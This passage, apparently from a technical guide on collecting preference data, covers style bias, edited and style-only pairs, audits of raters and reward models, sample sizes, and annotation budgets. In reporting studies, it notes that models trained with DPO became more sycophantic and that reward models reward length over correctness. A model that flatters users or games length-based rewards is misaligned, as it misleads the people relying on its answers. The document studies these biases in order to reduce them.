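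The experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mostly fit their rule. On CLAIR pairs, where a stronger model had improved Llama's answers, APO-zero gave the largest gains. Even the best APO-down version lost 1.05 points on the June benchmark questions. On pairs written mostly by models weaker than Llama, APO-down did better (2.70 against 0.80). The researchers also tracked r on 100 pairs held out from training. Under DPO it first rose, as with APO-zero, and then fell, as with APO-down. Developers can run the same check during training and stop or change the objective when the chosen answers start to lose probability.

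CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on their stepwise edits, each of which repairs one disliked span, could lead to "catastrophic degeneration", though they don't say how often. They therefore tried DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down for each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on validation data. That was APO-down for every kind of edited pair and DPO for ordinary comparisons.

This seems to contradict the CLAIR result, probably because Llama revised its own answers here and the team had already fine-tuned it on the finished rewrites. The chosen answer in an early step still contains most of the disliked spans, so the fine-tuned model could probably write a better one. The choice of objective therefore depends on who revised the answers and what the model has already learned, as well as on how small the edits are.

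Yu and colleagues changed the DPO loss in another way for RLHF-V, their project on image descriptions. Plain DPO sums the log probabilities of all tokens with equal weight. Their version takes a weighted average in which each token in a corrected segment counts five times as much as an unchanged one. If one token in 20 has changed, its share of the total weight rises from 5% to 21%. This focuses training more on the correction, but the loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it doesn't rule out displacement.

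The weighting helped only slightly. The model hallucinated in 55.5% of its answers with the weighting and 57.5% with plain DPO, a difference of about three answers out of 146. Plain DPO did worse on positions but better on numbers. It also came nowhere near collapsing, so plain DPO doesn't always fail on corrected pairs.

### Whether trained models become less biased

None of these studies tested whether training on edited pairs, rather than ordinary ones, reduced a model's preference for length, formatting or agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues report only overall quality, while Yu and colleagues report hallucinations and helpfulness. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report benchmark scores and answer length, but length depended heavily on the training objective. With the same CLAIR pairs, answers grew by 160 characters under one objective and by 2,559 under APO-down.

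Bharadwaj and colleagues measured style bias before and after training on extra pairs, but those pairs differed in style because an unwanted feature had been added to the rejected answer. After training, the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement with the human majority fell by about seven points, to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

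Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 3.4 for length, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The toy dataset suggests why such training can overshoot. The rejected answer always has more of the feature, so ds is −1 in every pair and the push on v stays negative even after v reaches 0. Before this training, the models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, so pushing them further from sycophancy increased the disagreement. GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test pairs, so the gains may be smaller for padding that people or other models write.

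The source of the labels can affect answer length too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels that marked the larger model's answer as better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper suggests the likely cause was GPT-4o's preference for long answers. That would favor labelling by construction, but neither set of labels came from style-matched pairs.

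A model may still learn to favor agreement when the preference pairs match in visible style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. The researchers then trained 15 models, each with a different pair of models supplying the chosen and rejected answers. The more sycophantic the model supplying the chosen answers was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the data were neutral. Counting headings and words wouldn't reveal this difference between the two models. Having the same model revise in both directions might reduce it, but the experiment didn't cover edited pairs.

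Removing one style difference can also make another more influential. Suppose chosen answers are both longer and more confident, and dq, both style differences and all three weights equal 1. Each pair pushes the weight on confidence up by 0.05. If the collector matches length but not confidence, the push rises to 0.12, because length no longer helps to explain the label.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a shift of this kind in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that subtracted points for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither. Sycophancy did not change significantly, and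 multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the penalty worked.

This experiment changed the reward, not the preference pairs, so it doesn't prove that matching length in the data would have the same effect. But few studies would have detected that effect. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases, and none had measured whether the trained language model became more confident.

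## Measuring the style preference that remains

A remedy can weaken a style preference without removing it, so the collector has to measure what is left. The collector can use three audits, listed in order of strength: comparing the style of chosen and rejected answers, planting pairs that differ only in style among the ordinary ones, and reversing which answer in a pair has the favored style. The first requires only the finished dataset, while the other two require new texts and new judgments.

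### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

The collector runs the feature counts used to check edited pairs on the whole dataset and reports, for each feature, how often the two answers differ and how often the chosen answer has more of it. The counts can be as simple as those in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which uses characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, exclamation marks, and double asterisks for bold type. Length needs a threshold below which answers are treated as equal, because nearly all answers differ by a few words.

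Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, made this comparison for MultiPref, leaving out ties. In 58.7% of the judgments, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of the time. In 26.4% of the judgments, only one answer contained Markdown, and that answer also won about 73% of the time. With length thresholds from 1.25 to 3, the longer answer's win rate stayed between 71% and 74%.

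We can't tell from these figures why the longer answers won, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can't tell from the votes either. If we add some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtract the same amount from every rater's taste for length, every predicted vote stays the same. We can therefore learn from the votes that one rater favors length more than another, but not whether the raters as a group reward length itself or the substance that comes with it.

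Finding no style difference between chosen and rejected answers can also mislead. Rewriting the answers in a common style makes them look alike even if raters like headings as much as before, and that preference will affect their choices again if they later judge unrewritten answers.

### Planting style-only pairs

In a style-only pair, dq is 0 by construction, so a consistent preference must come from style. The collector makes each pair by double rewriting, checks that both versions make the same claims, and mixes the style-only pairs with ordinary ones so that raters don't treat them differently. The collector should also randomize the order of the two versions, because some raters favor whichever answer comes first.

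Ferrara and colleagues tested how well such pairs measure a preference of known size. They added signatures with different first names to answers and simulated 60 raters who favored woman-coded names by an average of 1.00, in the units of b × ds. The estimate was 0.95 from pairs that differed only in the name, and 0.71 from all pairs in which just one name was woman-coded, many of which also differed in quality. In real data the estimate could instead be too high, because the favored style may usually come with better substance.

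Suppose a collector plants style-only pairs, and 124 of the raters' 200 choices favor the ornate version, the one with headings and bold type. The rate is 62%, and the rest follows from it:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034

95% interval = 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 55% to 69%

b × ds = ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

The last line inverts the sigmoid, where ln is the natural logarithm. Applying it to both ends of the interval gives a range of about 0.21 to 0.79 for b × ds.

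If the same pairs gave the earlier value of 1.5 without the remedy, the remedy removed about two thirds of the style effect. In the Great Wall pair, the false answer would now win 38% of the time, down from 62%.

A rate near 50% doesn't prove that the raters ignored style, because opposite tastes can cancel out. In the simulation by Ferrara and colleagues, the raters favored black-coded names by 1.13 on average, but one group of 20 leaned the other way, and the name-only pairs gave an estimate of just 0.70. The collector should look at each rater's choices as well as the total. If raters can mark "same substance", the collector should report how often they did so on these pairs and how the remaining choices split.

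Style-only pairs can't show whether raters let style override a difference in substance or use it only to break ties.

### How many choices the audit needs

An audit with 200 choices will probably detect a true rate of 60%, but not one of 55%. For a true rate p, the number of independent choices needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when raters have no preference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, known as 80% power. Detecting a rate of 60% requires about 190 choices, and detecting a rate of 55% requires about 780. With only 200 choices, the audit would miss a true rate of 55% about seven times in ten, so a result of "no significant preference" is hard to interpret without the confidence interval.

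These numbers assume independent choices, and repeated choices by one rater aren't independent. If each rater makes m choices, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same rater, the collector needs more choices by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The table applies this to the 200 choices in the example, with ρ = 0.1.

| Raters | Choices per rater | Factor | Equivalent independent choices | Interval around 62% |
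|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 55–69% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 105 | 53–71% |
| 5 | 40 | 4.9 | 41 | 47–77% |

With five raters, the interval includes 50%, so the same 124 choices no longer show a preference. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because five people are too few to estimate how much tastes vary. To detect a rate of 55%, the collector would need about 1,480 choices, ten from each of 148 people.

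The collector can estimate the interval with a bootstrap by drawing raters at random with replacement, keeping all of each rater's choices together, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. Choices about the same pair are also correlated, so the audit needs many different pairs as well as many raters.

### Reversing which answer has the favored style

This audit uses two answers that differ in substance, and raters compare them twice, with the styles swapped the second time. In the Great Wall example, they would first compare a long, warm, false answer with a curt, true one, and then a curt, false answer with a long, warm, true one. With the earlier values, raters would prefer the true answer 38% of the time when it is curt and 92% of the time when it is long and warm.

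The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which here gives −0.5 and 2.5. Half the difference between them is b × ds, or 1.5, and half their sum is the true answer's advantage in substance, or 1. The reversal measures how much style sways raters when the answers differ in substance, and also shows whether raters respond to substance at all. But the calculation assumes that the rewriting changes only style, and that style helps the better answer as much as the worse one.

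#### JudgmentBench's length reversal

*JudgmentBench* had 51 practicing lawyers compare outputs written to different intended levels of quality. Claude Opus 4.6 performed 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a court order, with prompts that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth and completeness. Across 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The output intended to be better was almost always longer, and a typical excellent output was twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task.

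The general notes printed for the lawyers don't mention length. They cover matters such as time limits and the lack of a tie option, and include an instruction to go with a slight preference when there seems to be no difference, "even if it feels like a coin toss". The instruction "Do not reward verbosity by itself" appears only in a prompt for GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check that the quality levels were distinguishable. The study therefore can't show whether an instruction to discount length would have changed the lawyers' choices.

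To reverse the length difference, the researchers kept each excellent output and had Claude rewrite the weaker one at the same intended quality. The new version had to be longer than the excellent output by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 1,800. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched with a pair they had judged before.

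| Comparison | Judgments | Preferred excellent output, before | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers split it into a part L that reverses with length and a part Q that stays the same. In percentage points:

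before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two rates gives L = 13.3, and adding the equations gives Q = 7.0. The excellent outputs originally beat chance by 20.3 points, so length accounts for 13.3 / 20.3, or about 66%, of that advantage. Using log-odds instead of percentage points gives 65%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

The estimate of length's share is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. The interval for the overall drop in preference, 11 to 41 points, is about twice as wide as it would be if all the choices were independent, because only 12 lawyers made them.

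The researchers don't call all of L bias, because the longer text may differ in more than length. Legal work is often better when it covers more exceptions and details, and a model asked for 1,800 words instead of 1,000 may add them. In that case, part of L belongs in dq. The model may also have padded the text to reach the target and made it worse, so L would understate the lawyers' preference for length.

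Puzzlingly, the lawyers in the original comparisons preferred the higher-quality output about as often when the difference in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%). The researchers suggest that lawyers may respond to which output is longer more than to how much longer it is. But the new outputs could also differ from the old ones in some other way. Regenerating the weaker output at its original length and having lawyers judge it again would be a useful control, because length couldn't explain any change in their preferences. Listing the claims in the short and long versions would show how much substance the extra words added.

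### Auditing a trained reward model

The same audits work on a reward model, and they are cheaper because there are no annotators to pay and fatigue is not a problem. On a style-only pair, the difference between the model's two scores is v × ds, the counterpart to b × ds.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, which is higher than the correct answer's score.

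The benchmark tests for this with more than 1,300 pairs of better and worse answers on chat, code, math and safety. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per pair. In the three "Easy" comparisons, the better answer has the richer style. In the three "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "Hard" ones the worse answer has the richer style. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three sets. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

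| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it chose the worse answer in most of the Hard comparisons. On math, its Hard accuracy was only 28.4%. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy in the table, but it did worse when the better answer had the richer style, which suggests that it favors short or plain answers, much like a rater who overcorrects for style.

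Part of the gap between Easy and Hard may reflect differences in content, not style. The short versions are summaries, and in the chat section the better answers shrank from an average of 351 tokens in plain text to 40. A model that rightly rewards completeness would therefore be less accurate on Hard comparisons. Even removing Markdown may have changed the content. GPT-4o had instructions not to alter it, but the better answers in the safety section fell from 385 tokens to 172.

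Those scores are from 2024 and don't describe current reward models, but researchers still use the test. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* and *BiasReducer* both used it to evaluate methods for removing style bias. *BiasReducer* also used JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven features including assertiveness and sycophancy, and built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from real votes. In each of its 1,000 pairs, the person chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. Using real votes avoids the side effects of rewriting, but a model that always prefers the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test needs a companion set in which the longer answer won.

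Newer reward models still seem to respond to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined five, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found that all five gave scores that correlated with length among answers to the same prompt. One correction moved that correlation closer to zero in every model. Ferrara and colleagues used another Skywork-Reward-V2 model to judge several trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Its average scores rose almost in step with the length of the answers, from 4.85 at 310 tokens to 6.70 at 383. The training may also have improved the answers, and neither result separates length from quality.

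The same doubt applies to language models that act as judges. In *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the output with the higher intended quality 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. This could reflect better judgment or a stronger preference for longer outputs, and the published reversal covers only the lawyers. *JudgmentBench* also tried to predict judges' choices from countable features such as word count, sentence length and headings. The predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4, where guessing scores 0.5. Model judges differ enough that a collector has to audit the one in use.

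A collector who uses DPO should also audit the trained language model, because the labels don't predict how much of a style it will adopt. On MultiPref, the raters favored length and Markdown about equally. After Ferrara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the labels with DPO, the average length of its answers rose from 289 to 385 tokens. The share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. But the model had still learned some of the raters' preference for Markdown. Its DPO scores predicted new labels 6.6 points more accurately on pairs that differed in Markdown than on other pairs. The audit should therefore cover both the model's answers and its DPO scores.

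### A reporting template

Anyone who publishes or buys preference data could use one copy of the following template for each style feature. The entries are invented and continue the example of the ornate answers.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exact wording about style; whether raters could mark a tie | "Give no weight to headings or bold type"; no ties |
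| Feature | How the collector counted it | At least one heading or bold phrase, in only one of the answers |
| Chosen and rejected answers | Share of pairs that differ; how often the answer with the feature won | 30% differ; ornate answer won 64% |
| Style-only pairs | Numbers of pairs, raters and choices; rate and interval; b × ds | 200 pairs, 20 raters, 10 choices each; 62% (53–71%); 0.49 |
| Same pairs without the remedy | Rate and b × ds from a comparable group of raters | 82%; 1.5 |
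| Differences between raters | Spread of individual rates | 3 of 20 raters chose the ornate version at least 9 times in 10 |
| Reversed pairs | How often the better answer won in each style; changes in substance | 82% when ornate, 62% when plain; 2 of 100 rewrites lost a claim |
| Trained model | Results on the same pairs, with and without the remedy | Ornate version scored higher in 58% of pairs; 74% without the remedy |
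| Not tested | Features and types of prompt left out | Warmth, confidence; no coding prompts |

The collector should also report results for each main type of prompt, since a preference for headings in coding answers could cancel out a dislike of them in casual conversation. Buyers should pay as much attention to the upper end of the interval as to the rate. In the example, the true rate could be as high as 71%, which corresponds to a b × ds of about 0.9, nearly twice the estimate.

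## What the remedies cost and how to choose among them

Human time makes up most of the cost of preference data. *Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of pairs written and labeled entirely by models at about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. At $30 an hour, two cents buys less than three seconds of a person's time. The cost of a remedy therefore depends mainly on how long people spend reading, editing and checking, and on how many pairs the collector has to discard.

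### Published times and prices

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) timed both editing and ordinary comparison. Crowd workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one short answer and correct them with "minimal local edits". Comparing four short answers to the same question, which gives six pairs, also took about six minutes. The table compares these times with those from three studies described earlier, pricing all the workers' time at $30 an hour.

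| Task | Source | Time | Pairs | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two long answers | CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 s | 1 | $3.49 |
| Compare them and mark spans for a model to rewrite | CH-Wang and colleagues | 455 s | 10.4 | $0.36 |
| Compare four short answers | Wu and colleagues | 6 min | 6 | $0.50 |
| Correct one short answer | Wu and colleagues | 6 min | 1 | $3.00 |
| Reverse the verdict of a film review | Kaushik and colleagues | 5 min | 1 | $2.50 |
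| Improve the style of a 205-word paragraph | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 7 min | 1 | $3.60 |

An edited pair costs about a tenth as much as an ordinary one in the span study by CH-Wang and colleagues, but six times as much in the study by Wu and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how each study counts pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues count one pair for the comparison and one for each disliked span, and each answer had about 4.7 disliked spans.

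Those 10.4 pairs have the same prompt, the same annotator and much of the same text, so a model learns less from them than from 10.4 pairs on different prompts. The formula for repeated choices by one rater gives a rough idea of how much less. If ρ is the overlap between two pairs from the same item, the 10.4 pairs are worth

10.4 / (1 + 9.4 × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that is 1.8 pairs at $2.08 each. With ρ = 1, it is a single pair at $3.79, which is more than an ordinary comparison costs. These values of ρ are invented, but the study's results suggest a large overlap, since 277 sampled edits trained almost as good a model as all 1,303. CH-Wang and colleagues themselves warn against simply counting pairs. The six pairs from four short answers also overlap, because a rater who has ranked the four answers has settled all six comparisons.

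Ordinary comparisons are often much cheaper than $3.49. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes ten seconds to five minutes. The span study used deliberately difficult questions about long documents, so its annotators probably spent most of their time reading. Marking spans would add proportionally more to a quick comparison.

There seems to be no published time or price for checking that a rewrite preserves meaning. The nearest figures are for checks on edited texts. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset of edited reviews, paid $0.25 per edit and $0.35 for checking ten texts. Judging by these prices, a check takes between a seventh and a quarter as long as an edit, or about one minute for a six-minute edit. Those checkers only had to classify a short text, so comparing two full answers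 claim by claim will take longer.

The cost of training raters to discount style also seems to be unpublished, although Wu and colleagues give some figures on screening. They reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question test and kept 15 workers. If each question took six minutes and reviewing each attempt took ten, both paid at $30 an hour, screening would have cost about $1,400, or $93 per worker kept. Skipping the test doesn't always save money. *CORE* used crowd workers without a screening test for part of its editing study, got poor work, and recruited graduate students instead.

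Asking for reasons also takes time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment took about 57 seconds, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. Writing a one-sentence reason should be much quicker.

### Estimating the cost from a pilot

A collector can time a small batch of each task and calculate

cost per usable pair = (hourly cost × hours per attempt + model calls) / share kept + one-off costs / number of usable pairs

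The hours must include checking and rework. They should also be based on the mean time per item rather than the median, because a few slow items can add a lot to the bill. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, helpfulness judgments took a mean of 57 seconds and a median of 47.

Guessing how long annotation will take risks underpaying workers. For *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), researchers expected a survey of 20 comparisons to take ten minutes, but it took 26, which cut the workers' effective pay from $8.70 an hour to $3.33.

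If the main task will involve longer answers than the pilot, the collector can record the size of each edit along with its time. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four experts each correct 200 answers to accounting questions. Their best measure of edit size explained 63% of the variation in editing time on held-out answers. For corrected machine translations, no measure explained more than 29%. Edit size is therefore better for estimating average editing time than for predicting how long an individual edit will take.

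The share of judgments kept matters as much as the time they take. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, for failed attention checks and similar problems. Wu and colleagues dropped ties, which made up about 12% of their comparisons, judging by the number of pairs left.

The next table compares the remedies for answers of about 200 words, under these assumptions:

- Every hour of human time costs $30, and every model call costs one cent.
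- Three raters judge each ordinary or rewritten pair, for three minutes each, including a one-sentence reason.
- A person takes six minutes to edit an answer, or four to mark the fault and supply the correct fact for a model. Another person checks the edit in two minutes.
- A meaning check takes two minutes for each rewritten answer.
- Checks reject 20% of edits and 10% of rewritten pairs. Failed attention checks and "same substance" or "unsure" verdicts remove 25% of comparisons.

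| Remedy | Rater or editor time | Checking | Model calls | Share kept | Cost per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person edits one answer | 6 min | 2 min | 0 | 80% | $5.00 |
| Person marks the fault, model edits | 4 min | 2 min | 2 | 80% | $3.78 |
| Common-style rewrite | 9 min | 4 min | 2 | 68% | $8.99 |
| Discount instruction | 9 min | – | 0 | 75% | $6.00 |

The ranking depends heavily on the number of raters. With one rater per pair, the discount instruction would cost $2.00 and be the cheapest remedy. Screening, training and audits are extra.

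### Less visible costs

Editing narrows the range of answers in the data by leaving out some of the best as well as the worst. Wang and colleagues also excluded answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because those answers needed no edit. Editors for *Beemo* (2024), a collection of model answers corrected by experts, could skip answers that needed no changes or too many. Common-style rewriting keeps the best and worst answers but narrows the range of styles.

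Pairs with matching styles also contain no information about which style users want. If both Great Wall answers are warm, a developer can't learn from the label whether people prefer a warm correction to a curt one. The style-only pairs from an audit can fill this gap cheaply if raters also judge them without the instruction to discount style. The collector should store those votes separately, so they can guide the model's style without affecting the labels for substance.

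Edited data also depend on the reviser's judgment. In *WANLI* (2022), a dataset of sentence pairs that a model wrote and people revised, many revisions greatly simplified the examples and brought back misleading patterns known from earlier datasets. The researchers therefore used a revision only when both annotators assigned to the example had revised it.

A narrower task makes the data depend less on who does the editing. In the span study, annotators showed negligible agreement on exactly which spans they liked or disliked, so a different annotator would have produced different pairs. They were free to mark anything, though, and might still have accepted each other's marks. Wu and colleagues asked about specific kinds of error, and in 92% of cases their workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

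### Choosing by situation

A collector can take each type of prompt through four questions and use the first remedy that fits:

1. **Is tone part of the request?** If the user wants comfort or a condolence message, raters should compare the original answers, with an instruction that counts the requested tone as substance and discounts other style. A common-style rewrite would remove part of what the user asked for.
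2. **Can someone name the fault and fix it locally?** For a wrong date or a false claim, a minimal edit is best. A person marks the fault and supplies the fact, a model makes the change, and another person checks it. Half the edits should be corruptions of good answers.
3. **Does the difference run through the whole answer?** If two answers use different methods or interpret the question differently, raters should compare common-style rewrites.
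4. **Does rewriting destroy the difference?** If the answers fail the meaning check repeatedly, raters should compare the originals with a discount instruction.

A collector with a small budget can have a model insert errors into answers that people have already verified. This is safer than having the model correct errors, because it doesn't have to produce the right answer. For the image dataset VaPR, people checked only 500 of 30,000 such pairs. At two minutes each, checking 500 pairs would cost $500. Some of the pairs should still be human-checked corrections, so that traces of editing appear in both preferred and rejected answers. The collector should also reserve money for an audit, even if that means collecting fewer pairs.

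Combining remedies often works better than choosing one. Ordinary comparisons can supply the variation in style that edited pairs lack, if annotators prefer the plainer answer often enough. They also cover faults that editors can't repair, and answers as the model writes them.

There seems to be no published test of the best ratio. *Skywork-Reward-V2* supports a similar division of effort, with a small core of human-verified pairs and a much larger set curated by models. It attributes most of the performance gains to the human effort, which covered only a couple of percent of the final data. But those were ordinary preference pairs, so the result doesn't show how many edited pairs a collector should use.

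### A budget for 5,000 pairs

Suppose a collector wants 5,000 pairs on factual questions. Of these, 4,000 are edited pairs, half corrections and half corruptions, and 1,000 are ordinary comparisons with a discount instruction. Each pair comes from a different prompt, which avoids the overlap in the span study. The times, prices and shares kept are the ones assumed above, and a corruption takes as long as a correction.

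| Item | Further assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 5,000 attempts at 6 minutes | $15,000 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1,333 attempts at 9 minutes | $6,000 |
| Screening | 190 applicants for 40 raters, about the pass rate in Wu and colleagues' study; 30-minute test, 10-minute review | $3,800 |
| Training | 40 raters for 1 hour | $1,200 |
| Style-only audit | 200 pairs with 4 minutes of checking each; 800 choices at 3 minutes | $1,600 |
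| Pilot | 200 edits and 100 comparisons, none of them reused | $1,050 |
| Supervision | 100 hours for guidelines, feedback and analysis | $3,000 |
| Model calls | 20,000, including the original answers and repeated edits | $200 |
| **Total** | | **$31,850** |

This comes to $6.37 per pair. For the audit, each of the 40 raters judges ten style-only pairs before seeing the discount instruction and ten others after training. Comparing the two rounds gives weaker evidence than randomly splitting the raters would, because practice could also change their choices, but it doesn't require a second group. According to the earlier calculation, 400 choices per round are enough to detect a 60% preference for the attractive version, but not a 55% one.

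The total depends most on the time per item. If editing and comparing overran by the same factor as the *MERIT* survey, the first two costs together would rise from $21,000 to about $54,800, and the total to about $65,700.

### When to stop a pilot

The collector should set the stopping rules before the pilot, or it will be tempting to excuse a bad result. For this budget, they could be:

- **Time:** If the average time per usable pair is more than 25% over plan, recalculate the budget before collecting more.
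- **Lost edits:** If fewer than half the edits for a type of prompt pass the checks, switch that type to comparisons. At a 50% pass rate, an edited pair costs about $6, the same as an ordinary one. With 200 attempts, the pilot measures an 80% pass rate to within about six points, but the estimate for a single type of prompt will be much rougher.
- **Style in the edits:** If a classifier that sees only style features guesses more than 92 of 160 unseen labels correctly, revise the editing prompt and test a new batch. If two revisions fail, change the reviser or the remedy.
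- **Style in the ratings:** If trained raters choose the attractive version of style-only pairs as often as they did before training, stop relying on the instruction and rewrite both answers.
- **Ready to start:** Begin the main collection once a fresh batch of 50 edits and 50 comparisons passes the checks without any change to the guidelines. A batch this small can only catch large problems, so the same checks should continue during collection.
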